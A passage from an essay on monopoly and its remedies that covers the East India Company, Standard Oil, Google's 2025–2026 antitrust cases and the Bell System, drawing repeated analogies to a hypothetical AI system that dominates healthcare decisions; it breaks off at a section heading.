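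Bogart counts 57 MPs who represented the company's interests in 1784, about a tenth of the House of Commons, and 101 in 1805, about 15%. DT Next reports that around 40% of MPs owned company shares, but a small shareholder would not necessarily have voted as the company wished. In 1790, 35 of the MPs Bogart counts supported the government and 25 supported the opposition. This split may have been more useful to the company than a single party, since any government risked losing the support of some company MPs.

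### Why Parliament rescued the company in 1773

Conquest did not keep the company solvent. By 1770–71 its military and commercial spending in Bengal was £3.21 million, 50% more than its revenue there, yet the shareholders voted themselves a dividend of 12.5%. The company was also borrowing from its own officials, who lent it their private profits in India and were repaid in London. A banking panic in June 1772 then made credit scarce. According to Robins, the company had over £1.5 million in outstanding bills and owed £300,000 to the Bank of England and nearly £1 million in unpaid taxes. By August the directors were secretly telling the government that they needed at least £1 million.

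In 1773, Parliament lent the company £1.4 million and in return required it to recognise the British state's ultimate authority over its Indian territories. The Regulating Act, passed that year, created a governor-general with a council of four to oversee those territories. The prime minister, Lord North, told Parliament that the Crown would govern them better than directors who were "incapable of governing", but his government left the company in charge.

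Part of the reason was money. From 1767 until its finances failed, the company paid the government £400,000 a year. Customs duties on its trade also made up 7.5% of government revenue in 1770, by Bogart's figures. Its shares helped support public credit, so a collapse would have hurt the state as well as the shareholders.

The government also had no administration that could take over from the company. *Company-state at home* (Hutkova, Dal Bó and colleagues, 2025) shows that the government relied on the company even to collect customs on the East Indies trade, because it could not manage a large bureaucracy or carry out the complex calculations. If it needed the company's help to tax tea in London, it could not have collected land taxes in Bengal by itself. The company also paid for the army that kept the French out of India. If Parliament had removed the company, it would have lost the taxes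 the company paid, its administration and its army.

The company repaid the loan in 1777, but the rescue still harmed Britain, because Parliament had also tried to help the company sell its surplus tea in the American colonies. Colonists in Boston threw the tea into the harbour, and the colonies declared independence within three years.

### How Parliament took the powers back

Company MPs and their allies made the next steps difficult. When the charter came up for renewal, North asked for a £2 million loan and threatened to end the monopoly, but in 1781 he settled for a share of high dividends and a single payment of £400,000, which the company did not pay in full. In 1783 the minister Charles James Fox proposed much stronger government control. The directors and shareholders worked with the king to defeat the bill in the House of Lords, which helped to bring down the government.

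The new prime minister, William Pitt, succeeded in 1784 with an act that left the company in place but put a Board of Control above it. The board's six members, all appointed by the government, could direct company policy, and the government had the final say on the company's senior appointments in India. MPs also impeached Hastings for his conduct as governor-general. His trial opened in 1788, and the Lords acquitted him in 1795.

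The monopoly survived the 1793 charter renewal almost intact, even though manufacturers in Manchester and merchants in Liverpool wanted to export to India themselves. The company only had to reserve 3,000 tons of shipping a year for British manufactured goods. War with France was approaching, and the government needed the company's help to defend India.

In 1813 Parliament opened the India trade to everyone. The manufacturers had grown richer and better organised, and they and their allies sent 130 petitions. The company had also lost support in government. After an assassin killed the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, in May 1812 and an election followed, the share of company MPs on the government's side fell from 57% to 28%. Bogart treats the assassination as one of several causes, and it was probably not the main one. The government's chief negotiator already favoured open trade, and the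 company's shares fell only 6.4% relative to the Bank of England's between Perceval's death and the debate on the charter.

The state's finances help explain why Parliament ended the company's Indian monopoly but let it keep its monopoly of the China trade for another 20 years. Between 1790 and 1810, customs on the company's goods other than tea, most of them from India, fell from 4% of government revenue to 0.2%, so the state no longer needed the money from the Indian monopoly when Parliament ended it. Customs on tea from China rose from 1.9% to 4.5% over the same period.

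In 1833 Parliament ended the company's China monopoly and the rest of its commercial business. The company, which Elizabeth had chartered to trade, stayed on as the government of British India and continued to pay dividends to its shareholders. After a huge rebellion in northern India in 1857, Parliament transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown in 1858. The company closed in 1874.

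In 1858 the British state took over the company's army and tax system, but the people of India did not gain control of their government. DT Next notes that Britain continued to exploit India's economy much as before. Bengal suffered another great famine in 1943, still under British rule. Nationalising an AI system that decides medical claims could similarly leave patients facing the same system under a different owner.

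### Where the comparison with a modern firm fails

Dalrymple's essay in DT Next compares the company with today's technology firms, but acknowledges that these firms have no standing armies and have conquered no territory. This difference is very large, because the company could collect taxes by force and hang people who resisted. The owner of a hospital system can threaten to withdraw its service, but it cannot send soldiers when a minister cancels the contract. The owner also operates in a country where patients can vote, whereas the people of Bengal had no vote in the Parliament that supervised their rulers.

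The other main difference is the charter, which made the company both stronger and easier to control. It legally barred English competitors, a protection that an AI supplier would normally lack. But from the mid-eighteenth century it had an expiry date. In 1813 and 1833 the monopoly would lapse unless Parliament renewed it, so Parliament could end it without proving in court that the company had done anything wrong. An AI supplier that gains its share of an industry through hundreds of separate contracts has no single charter that a legislature can decline to renew.

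## Standard Oil and Google, two monopolies given opposite remedies

To end a monopoly, American authorities have to prove in court that the company broke the law, and then persuade a judge to order a remedy. They cannot simply let a charter lapse, as Parliament did with the East India Company's. The government proved its case against Standard Oil, which refined most of America's oil, and against Google, which answers most of the country's internet searches. The Supreme Court broke Standard Oil into 34 companies in 1911, but federal judges declined to break up Google in September 2025 and again in September 2026.

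### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 covers agreements between companies, and Section 2 covers the conduct of a single company. Section 2 makes it an offence to "monopolize" a market, but Congress did not define the word. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in 1966, in *United States v. Grinnell*. A company violates Section 2 if it has monopoly power and gained or kept that power deliberately, rather than through a better product, greater business skill or good luck.

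A company can therefore lawfully hold a 90% share and charge a monopoly price if customers prefer its product. The offence is exclusionary conduct, which keeps competitors out without giving customers a better deal. If one AI system set four-fifths of a country's health premiums because it priced risk best, its owner would not violate section 2, but it might if it paid hospitals to refuse a rival's software. A legislature that wanted to limit the owner's power even without such conduct would need a different law.

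### How Standard Oil came to control refining

John D. Rockefeller and his partners incorporated Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870, with about a tenth of American refining. Its main product was kerosene for lamps. Refineries were cheap to build, so the industry had too many of them, and a refiner's profit depended heavily on what it paid the railroads. The railroads gave large shippers secret discounts, or rebates. Some of Standard's rebates reflected real savings for the railroads. Standard promised one railroad 60 carloads a day, which let the railroad run whole trains of oil and cut the round trip to New York from about 30 days to ten.

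The South Improvement Company, a scheme that three railroads and a few refiners agreed on in 1872, went much further. The railroads would raise their official rates, but members would get a rebate on their own shipments and a payment, called a drawback, on their competitors' shipments. According to Ron Chernow's 1998 biography *Titan*, members were to receive 40 cents for each barrel of crude they sent to Cleveland and another 40 cents for each barrel a competitor sent there. Savings on freight cannot explain the drawback. Oil producers responded with a boycott, and the scheme collapsed within weeks. By then Standard had bought 22 of its 26 competitors in Cleveland, and some of the sellers later said they had sold because they feared the scheme.

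Standard then bought refiners in Pittsburgh, Philadelphia and New York. By the late 1870s it also owned most of the pipelines that carried crude from the wells to the railroads. In 1879 an independent company, Tidewater, opened a long-distance pipeline over the Allegheny mountains that bypassed the railroads. Standard built its own long-distance pipelines, and in 1883 the two companies agreed to divide the traffic, with 88.5% going to Standard. Many refiners outside the group now depended on a competitor to deliver their crude.

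By 1880 Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining. Legally it was dozens of companies, partly because Ohio restricted a company's right to own shares in companies elsewhere. In 1882 the owners of about 40 companies handed their shares to nine trustees, who ran the whole group and paid the owners dividends. Antitrust law takes its name from this arrangement. Ohio's supreme court ordered the Ohio company to leave the trust in 1892, but the same people kept running the group. By 1899 they had moved it into a holding company in New Jersey, which had changed its law to allow one.

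### The dispute over Standard's methods

The economist John McGee went through the trial record and argued in *Predatory Price Cutting* (1958) that it contained very little evidence that Standard sold oil below cost wherever it had a competitor, drove the competitor out and then raised the price, as is popularly believed. He also thought the tactic made no sense, because a company with 90% of a town's sales loses nine dollars for every dollar its competitor loses. The competitor can close and reopen when the price recovers, or someone else can buy the plant cheaply and start again. Buying the competitor would be cheaper, and Standard usually did so, often on terms good enough that the seller came to work for it.

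McGee's account doesn't explain why people didn't keep building refineries to sell to Standard, if refineries were cheap to build and Standard paid well for them. Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein offered an answer in a 1996 paper, *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*. They argued that transport was the hard stage to enter. Three railroads wanted to keep rates high, but each was tempted to undercut the other two, and Standard shipped enough oil to police them. The South Improvement contracts gave the Pennsylvania Railroad 45% of the traffic and the other two 27.5% each, and a large shipper could enforce these shares by moving its oil away from any railroad that took too much. In return, the railroads charged Standard's rivals more. After this 1872 scheme failed, Standard and the railroads reached similar arrangements later in the decade.

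Granitz and Klein's account seems more convincing because it explains why new refiners stayed out. The tactic they describe is also cheaper than cutting prices, because a company bears the cost of its own price cuts, while Standard shared in the profits of the railroad cartel. The owner of a hospital records system could use the same tactic by making its records hard for competing software to read, without selling anything at a loss.

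### Payments to politicians, and the 1911 order

The journalist Henry Demarest Lloyd joked in 1881 that Standard had done everything with the Pennsylvania legislature "except refine it". Better evidence of the company's political influence came out in 1908, when the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst began publishing letters by John Archbold, who ran the company day to day. Archbold had sent Senator Joseph Foraker of Ohio tens of thousands of dollars and asked for his help against bills the company opposed. Foraker replied that the money was partly legal fees, which senators could then lawfully earn, and partly a loan he had repaid, but the letters ended his career in the Senate.

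Standard also gave $250,000 to William McKinley's presidential campaign in 1896. In 1904 its managers gave about $100,000 to Theodore Roosevelt's, and two years later his administration sued the company. By Zingales's account of how market power turns into political power, donations this large from a company with so much to lose should have bought more protection. But Zingales also lists a free press among the conditions that weaken the loop. Ida Tarbell's history of the company ran in *McClure's Magazine* from 1902 to 1904 and turned many readers against it. In 1906 the Bureau of Corporations, a new federal agency, reported that Standard was still getting secret railroad rates.

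The government sued in November 1906 and won in the lower court three years later. On 15 May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the break-up. It held that the Sherman Act forbids only unreasonable restraints of trade, but found Standard's conduct unreasonable. The New Jersey holding company had six months to hand its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders.

### What the break-up changed

It is hard to say how much of the later competition the court caused, because Standard's share of refining had already been falling for years, from about 90% in 1880 to 82% in 1899 and 64% in 1911. Standard alone would have contributed 8,100 points to the concentration index in 1880 and about 4,100 in 1911. Prospectors had found oil in Texas, Oklahoma and California, where new companies such as Gulf and Texaco grew up outside Standard's pipelines. Demand was also moving from kerosene to fuel oil and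 gasoline.

Standard Oil's shareholders did very well after the break-up. Each received a proportional stake in every successor, so Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of the old company, owned about a quarter of each of the 34. Chernow reports that shares in the New Jersey company rose from $360 to $595 between January and October 1912, and that Rockefeller's fortune peaked at about $900 million in 1913. Cars were driving up demand for gasoline, and the break-up revealed assets whose value investors had not known. The rise in share prices therefore doesn't show that the remedy failed, although investors clearly did not expect competition to ruin the successors.

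Consumers gained little from the breakup at first. Kerosene had already become much cheaper under the monopoly, thanks to plentiful crude and better refining. After gasoline prices jumped in late 1915, the Federal Trade Commission investigated and found that the successors still kept to separate sales territories, which it blamed on their common shareholders. Several years after the breakup, many of the 34 legally separate companies were not yet competing with one another.

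The clearest benefit of the break-up was in technology. William Burton, a chemist at Standard's Indiana subsidiary, had a process that got much more gasoline from a barrel of crude by heating it under pressure. Directors in New York thought it too dangerous and refused to pay for it. After the break-up, the Indiana company's own board approved it, and other refiners soon paid to use it. In *Rewriting History*, a 1995 paper on the early cases, the economists William Comanor and F. M. Scherer argue that the oil industry did better in the long run than steel, where the Supreme Court declined to break up US Steel in 1920. The comparison covers only a few industries, which also differed in many other ways. But the Burton process does show that central control can hold back a useful technology, a harm that prices would not reveal.

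### How Google kept its share of search

Google won its position in the way section 2 allows. Vaheesan (2026) recounts in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that Google entered a market full of search engines in the late 1990s and beat them with better results. By 2009 it handled about 80% of American searches, and by 2020 nearly 90%. The Federal Trade Commission closed its inquiry into Google's search business in January 2013 without suing, although its staff had recommended a case over some of the company's practices.

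The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020 over how it had kept its lead in search. Google paid Apple, Samsung, mobile networks and browser makers to make it the default search engine, the one a device uses unless its owner picks another. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022, according to Vaheesan. About half of all American searches went through the defaults covered by these contracts. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the contracts were exclusionary and that Google had broken section 2 of the Sherman Act.

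Search engines improve with use. When people click the fourth result and ignore the first three, the engine starts to rank it higher. Mehta found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and the gap mattered most for unusual queries. In an analysis of 3.7 million distinct phrases typed into Google or Microsoft's Bing, 93% had appeared only on Google and under 5% only on Bing, so Bing had no click data for most of them.

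Better results bring in more advertising revenue per search, which helps Google pay for the next default-placement deal. Suppose a search earns Google 6 cents and a rival 4 cents. Google can pay Apple 4.5 cents for it and keep 1.5, while the rival would lose money by matching the offer. The rival never gets the queries that would improve its results, so it still earns only 4 cents per search. User data matters in this market, whatever its role in training AI models today.

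Google's defence is that Apple and its other partners chose the best product. This has some support, since many users switched back to Google after Firefox made Yahoo its default in 2014. But Bing had about 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, so defaults clearly matter too, even if people who dislike Bing avoid Edge. Google is still making its argument on appeal, where its lawyers wrote, "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026).

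### The search remedy of September 2025

The government asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome, the browser many people use to reach its search engine, and to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. He refused both requests on 2 September 2025, but he barred Google from making its default deals exclusive and later limited them to one year at a time. Google must also give qualifying competitors part of its index of the web and some of its data on how people use search results. For a limited time, it must let them buy its search results to show to their own users. The order lasts six years, and a technical committee helps enforce it.

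Mehta let Google keep Chrome partly because of an earlier case. In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split in two, but an appeals court reversed the order the following year because it wanted stronger proof that the unlawful conduct had caused the monopoly. Mehta found that Google's contracts had helped to preserve its monopoly, but he did not think they explained enough of it to justify forcing a sale. This standard makes it hard to break up a company that first won by being better, because nobody can know what share it would have had if it had then behaved lawfully.

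Mehta worried that banning Google's payments would hurt the companies that receive them. Vaheesan, who works at the Open Markets Institute, a group that filed briefs supporting the government, answers that Apple, Samsung and Verizon would manage without the money. They surely would, but Mozilla, the small organisation behind Firefox, gets most of its revenue from Google and might not. A ban could have weakened one of the few independent browsers, which shows how a monopolist's payments can make other companies depend on the monopoly.

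### The advertising case

The second case concerned the tools used to sell advertising space on other companies' websites. Publishers, such as newspapers, manage their space with an ad server, and Google's DFP was the leading one. An ad exchange then auctions the space while the page loads. Google also owned the leading exchange, AdX, as well as AdWords, a tool that huge numbers of advertisers used to bid. Publishers needed AdX to reach those advertisers, and Google gave full access to AdX only to publishers that used DFP. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had unlawfully tied the two products together and monopolised the markets for ad servers and ad exchanges.

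The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell AdX and eventually DFP. They also wanted Google to publish the code DFP uses to pick a winning ad, which would have let outsiders check DFP's decisions even without a sale. Judge Brinkema rejected both proposals on 2 September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). In her full opinion, unsealed two weeks later, she called a sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

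Google must instead make its tools work with those of its competitors. AdX has to send live bids to other ad servers, DFP has to treat other exchanges as it treats AdX, and AdWords may not favour Google's own exchange. Google must also tell publishers more about how its auctions work. The Department of Justice (2026) called this substantial relief and pointed out that Google had offered several of the concessions only under pressure at trial. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, agrees that the interoperability rules are a good first step. But the order runs for six years rather than the fifteen the government wanted, leaves out the tool that the largest advertisers use, and contains almost none of the protection against retaliation that the government requested.

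Brinkema thought a sale would be too complex and noted that the government had found no committed buyer. Montoya finds the point about buyers odd, because buyers in any large deal want to inspect a business before they commit. The concern about complexity has some support in Google's estimate that the exchange handles 55 million requests a second, cited in ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026).

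The government mainly objected to relying on conduct rules at all. Its lawyers warned that Google could adjust its algorithms in ways too subtle to detect. Google's past conduct supported their objection, since according to Montoya it had repeatedly replaced one unfair policy with another when customers complained. Brinkema answered that courts do not break up companies just to be certain that they will obey the law in future. Detecting violations would be harder with an AI system that decides medical claims. A monitor can check whether two pieces of software exchange data, but showing that a model had become slightly harsher on a rival hospital's patients would take a great deal of statistical work.

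Reason's *Judge rejects Trump administration's plan to break up Google's ad business* (2026) disagrees, objecting to punishing a company for building the best product. The case wasn't about quality, which weakens that argument. Brinkema had already found that publishers used DFP because they needed AdX, not because they thought DFP was better.

### Competition from AI as a reason for restraint

Generative AI hardly featured in the search trial of 2023, but by the remedies hearings in 2025 it had become Google's best argument. Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". People had started asking ChatGPT questions they would once have typed into Google, and an Apple executive testified that searches in its Safari browser had just fallen for the first time. Mehta thought the new AI companies had more money and better technology to challenge Google than almost any search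 company in decades.

The case for Mehta's caution is that a judge who orders a sale has to forecast the market. A sale takes years and is hard to reverse, whereas a court can tighten a conduct order that proves too weak. If a new technology is about to erode the monopoly anyway, a break-up risks damage for little gain. Standard Oil's history gives this some support, since its market share fell by about a quarter before the Supreme Court acted. Mehta also used AI as a reason to extend his order. The ban on exclusive deals covers Gemini, Google's AI assistant, so Google cannot repeat its search strategy with AI assistants.

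Critics reply that the forecast is already proving wrong. Montoya argues that Google is using AI to strengthen its hold on search, where it now puts Gemini's answers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported its first quarter with over $100 billion in revenue less than two months after the ruling, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Google's corporate parent posts first-ever quarter with $100B in revenue*. ABC News reports that by September 2026 Alphabet's share price had risen 45% since the search remedy. This doesn't settle the matter, because Alphabet also sells cloud computing and AI, which could have raised its share price even as its hold on search weakened. Market shares in a few years will be better evidence.

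A more basic criticism is that a monopolist can use its old profits to win the new market. The states argue, in a brief quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, that without a ban on payments Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". One-year, non-exclusive contracts make this harder but do not prevent it, because Google can still outbid everyone each year.

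The reasoning was weaker in the advertising case. Brinkema accepted that AI had not yet changed advertising technology as much as search, but thought that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" might overtake a long effort to dismantle Google's business, according to TechSpot. Some disruption is nearly always imminent in a fast-moving industry, so the owner of an AI system that ran most hospitals could make the same argument every year about the next year's models. A court could guard against this by ordering a sale that takes effect only if competition has not improved by a set date. The government proposed a similar order for Google's Android operating system, but Mehta rejected it.

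### The appeals as of December 2026

Neither Google case is over. Google appealed in the search case on 16 January 2026 and asked for the ruling to be paused, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). The government also appealed, and wants the court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, so a decision is unlikely before 2027.

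Meanwhile, Google and the government are arguing about what the existing order means. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that in October Google told Mehta's court the government was demanding more than he had ordered. In the advertising case, the Justice Department left open the possibility of appealing the refusal to order a sale. Google has appealed, and Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* describes publishers' efforts to stop it from delaying a separate trial in New York.

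### Comparing the two

| | Standard Oil | Google search | Google advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government sues | November 1906 | October 2020 | January 2023 |
| Court finds a violation | November 1909 | August 2024 | April 2025 |
| Remedy | Break-up, May 1911 | Conduct rules, September 2025 | Conduct rules, September 2026 |
| Time from complaint to remedy | 4.5 years, including the appeal | Nearly 5 years, before the appeal | 3 years and 7 months, before the appeal |

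Choosing a conduct remedy did not make the Google cases much quicker. For both Standard Oil and Google, the longer delay came before anyone sued. Standard had about 90% of refining by 1880, 26 years before the government sued it, and Google had about 80% of searches by 2009, 11 years before the government sued it. An AI system that took over hospital scheduling would have similarly long to make itself indispensable.

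Standard Oil was much easier to break up than Google would be. It had grown by buying companies, which still had their own charters, refineries and managers, so the court mainly had to redistribute shares. Google built its search engine itself. Its advertising tools came partly from its purchase of DoubleClick, but engineers have since merged them with the rest of Google's systems. American authorities have not broken up a monopoly of this size since AT&T agreed to a split in 1982. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that three out of three attempts to break up large technology companies have failed, including the FTC's case against Meta.

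Some of that difficulty may come from the government's poor preparation. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton, interviewed in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026), says the government lacked the engineers to rebut Google's claim that separation was nearly impossible. He also finds it strange that moving Google's advertising software would take so long when the company advertises how well Gemini rewrites code. He has a point, and it will get stronger as AI takes over more programming. Separating two companies' software could become fairly cheap, though finding a buyer and retraining staff might not.

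The remedies also differed in who made decisions afterward. The 1911 order moved decisions from the head office in New York to 34 separate boards, although the companies had the same owners and were slow to compete. The Google orders leave Google to make its own decisions but restrict some of them for six years. If the orders work, competitors will grow enough in that time to limit Google's power after the rules expire; otherwise, the government will have to start again.

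The judges who broke up Standard Oil in 1911 could not copy a refinery, but a court splitting the owner of a dominant AI system could give each successor a full copy of the model. At first, every copy would set the same premium for the same patient and refuse the same claims. A concentration index based on the number of companies would fall immediately, but one based on independent decision-makers would fall only as the successors retrained their copies on different data and for different aims. Shareholders who owned stakes in several successors might give them little reason to do this quickly.

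## The Bell System, a monopoly run as one regulated network

In suing Standard Oil and Google, the government treated competition as the cure for monopoly. For most of the twentieth century, the United States instead let the Bell System, a group of companies under American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), run nearly the whole telephone network, while public commissions approved its prices. This is the closest precedent for letting one AI system run an industry and regulating it like a utility. The arrangement lasted about 70 years, until the government and AT&T agreed in 1982 to split the system up.

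### One system and universal service

The original telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent companies then opened exchanges. By 1907 they had about half of the country's telephones. Competing exchanges in the same town usually did not connect, so a shop that wanted calls from all its customers had to rent two telephones. Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, argued that a telephone becomes more valuable as it reaches more people, and that one company should therefore run a single network. His slogan was "one policy, one system, universal service". At first, universal service mainly meant that any telephone could reach any other, and the promise to serve every household came later.

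Vail bought competitors and welcomed regulation, according to a history from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which later regulated AT&T. He also bought control of the telegraph company Western Union. The Justice Department sued, and in December 1913 AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury offered a settlement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, AT&T promised to sell its stake in Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies when the federal regulator objected, and let independent exchanges connect to its long-distance lines. Wilson (1913), in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, called it "very gratifying" that the company would adjust to competition.

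The Kingsbury Commitment did little for competition. It covered only long-distance calls, so two exchanges in one town could still refuse each other's local calls. In 1921 Congress let telephone companies merge if the regulator approved. By 1956 AT&T owned or controlled 98% of long-distance facilities and 85% of local ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017).

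AT&T had to serve anyone who would pay the published price, and in return it faced very little competition. No single contract set out this bargain with the public. State commissions approved local prices, and from 1934 the FCC approved interstate ones. The federal government took control of the telephone system for a year from August 1918, but it left Bell's managers in place and then handed the system back.

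### Rate-of-return regulation

A commission could not simply tell AT&T to charge what a competitive company would, because there was no such company to copy. Commissions instead worked out how much money the company needed:

allowed revenue = operating cost + (allowed return × capital)

Suppose a telephone company has operating costs of $600 million a year and capital of $2 billion, which is the value of its exchanges, wires and buildings after depreciation. If the commission allows a return of 8% on that capital, the company's allowed revenue is $600 million + $160 million = $760 million a year. With 4 million lines, that is $190 a line per year, or about $16 a month.

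The formula limits profit, but it also weakens the company's incentive to cut costs. If the company cuts $20 million from its operating costs, the commission will lower its allowed revenue by $20 million at the next review. And because the company earns its profit on capital, it gains by using more capital than the job needs if the allowed return is higher than what investors demand (Averch and Johnson, 1962, *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint*).

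Suppose the company's investors would accept a 6% return, and the company could spend $100 million on automatic switches that would save $5 million a year in wages. Ignoring wear, the switches would cost $6 million a year in returns to investors, so buying them would waste $1 million a year. But the commission would lower the operating costs in the formula by $5 million and raise the allowed return by $8 million. Customers would pay $3 million more a year, and the company would make $2 million more profit. An AI company regulated this way would have a similar reason to build too many data centres.

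Averch and Johnson added that such a company might enter another regulated market at a loss and drive out rivals with lower costs, because the capital it used there would also count toward its allowed profit. They thought the model helped to explain the telephone industry. Later tests, mostly on electricity companies, gave mixed results. The effect disappears if the commission sets the return no higher than investors demand. Generous regulation helped AT&T pay for Bell Laboratories, where researchers invented the transistor and the solar cell.

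The commissions also needed to know the company's costs, and mostly they had to ask the company for them. Bell's local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, which AT&T owned. If Western Electric overcharged for a switch, the inflated price became part of the local company's capital, and customers paid a return on it. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the FCC said in the early 1970s that it could not effectively regulate Western Electric's pricing. An AI system's costs would be even harder to check. If the owner had trained one model for hospitals, insurers and twenty other industries, a regulator would have to decide how much of the training cost hospital patients should pay.

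### The 1956 decree and Bell's patents

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The company turned for help to the Defense Department, which depended on Bell Laboratories for military research. *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (Greene, 1983), the judge's opinion in the later case, recounts that the secretary of defense wrote to the attorney general that a separation would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation". AT&T had drafted the letter. According to an AT&T lawyer, the attorney general suggested that the company look for concessions that would do it "no real injury".

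The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and later ones for a reasonable fee, and stay out of businesses other than telecommunications. Three large companies that already had licensing deals with Bell, including General Electric, did not get the free licences.

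Watzinger and colleagues measured how the free licences affected later inventions. A new patent has to cite the older ones it builds on, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. They compared 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with about 70,000 other patents of the same age, in the same technical class and with the same number of earlier citations. Until 1954 other companies cited the two groups equally often. From 1955 to 1960 they cited the Bell patents an estimated 17% more than they would have without the free licences, at about 0.135 citations per patent a year instead of 0.115. Young, small companies and individual inventors cited them 32% more, and all others only 6% more.

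The rise began a year before the decree, but AT&T had proposed compulsory licensing in 1954, so companies could have expected it. Citations from the companies that got no free licences did not rise, which makes it less likely that Bell's patents just happened to cover fields that were about to grow quickly. The estimate that the extra inventions were worth up to $5.7 billion is much less certain, because it assumes that none of them would have existed without the licences.

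Innovation did not increase in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. In the published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) report a lasting gain only outside telecommunications. Anyone could use Bell's technology to build a better telephone, but Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones. If the owner of a dominant hospital AI also controlled what hospitals bought, an order to license its model would probably fail in the same way.

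Clear terms may matter more than the price of a licence. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger found that use of the transistor spread rapidly after AT&T began licensing its transistor patents on standard terms in 1952. A later cut in royalties did not increase the spread further.

### How competitors got into the network

AT&T did not let customers attach other companies' equipment to its lines. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold the Carterfone, a device that linked two-way radios to the telephone network. In 1968 the FCC ruled that AT&T could not ban it, because it did not harm the network. AT&T then required competitors' equipment to connect through a protective device that AT&T supplied. Evidence at the later trial indicated that the devices were overpriced and often delivered late, and that AT&T did not require them for identical equipment of its own.

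The FCC eventually replaced the protective devices with certification, which let any equipment that met a technical standard connect directly. AT&T had predicted damage to the network, but Greene noted that it could not prove any at trial. The warning had been hard to dismiss because AT&T knew the network much better than its regulators did. A hospital regulator would be in the same position if the owner of a scheduling system warned that a rival's software would endanger patients.

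Competition in long-distance service began with microwave radio, which could carry calls between cities without copper wires. In 1969 the FCC let a small company called MCI build a microwave link between Chicago and St. Louis for business customers. MCI needed Bell's local wires at both ends, and AT&T refused to provide some kinds of connection until the FCC ordered it to in 1974. MCI also had to go to court for the right to offer ordinary long-distance calls, which it won in 1978. A jury later awarded MCI $1.8 billion in damages, though the courts greatly reduced the sum.

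AT&T argued in its defence that MCI was "creamskimming", or taking only the most profitable routes. AT&T charged the same price for calls over the same distance, however expensive the route was to run. Suppose a call costs 10 cents to carry between two large cities and 30 cents between two small towns, traffic is equal, and AT&T charges 20 cents for both. A competitor can offer the city call for 15 cents, and AT&T must then raise the small-town price or lose money. Greene answered that no FCC rule had directly required uniform prices, and that by the mid-1970s the FCC was clearly promoting competition. But AT&T was right that competition would make it hard to keep using some customers' payments to subsidise others.

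### The 1982 settlement

The Justice Department sued again in November 1974, this time under the Sherman Act's ban on monopolisation. AT&T then had a million employees and revenue equal to 1.7% of GDP, a larger share than Apple's in 2020. The case took more than six years to reach trial. The Defense Department again wanted a settlement, as did others in the Reagan administration. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, refused to drop the case and promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". Because he would not give in, the state's dependence on Bell did not save the company as it had in 1956.

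AT&T settled in January 1982, shortly before the trial would have ended. It agreed to give up its 22 local companies, which became seven regional ones, often called the Baby Bells. It kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, and was free to enter new markets such as computing. The plan was to separate the local wires, which seemed to be a natural monopoly, from the parts of the business where competition was possible. A local company that sold no long-distance service would have no reason to give MCI worse connections than it gave AT&T.

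The court received more than 600 comments. Many people wrote to defend the old system, saying that AT&T had given excellent, affordable service, including to poor and rural customers, and had paid small investors a steady dividend. They had a good case, since more than 90% of American households had a telephone. But customers didn't know about the products AT&T had held back. An engineer at Bell Laboratories built an answering machine in 1934, and AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared people would make fewer calls if they might be recorded.

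Greene agreed that Bell Laboratories had served the country well and that the company's managers had mostly been careful with their power. He still found it "antithetical to our political and economic system" for one company to control such an important industry, because later managers might be less careful. He also rejected conduct rules, the remedy that judges later chose for Google. He wrote that for 30 years AT&T had tended to adopt a new exclusionary practice whenever regulators or courts stopped an old one. Two former heads of the FCC bureau responsible for AT&T had testified that the bureau could never enforce the law against the company, partly because it struggled to get information. A court would have needed a similar bureau of its own to enforce conduct rules.

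### Why the network could be split

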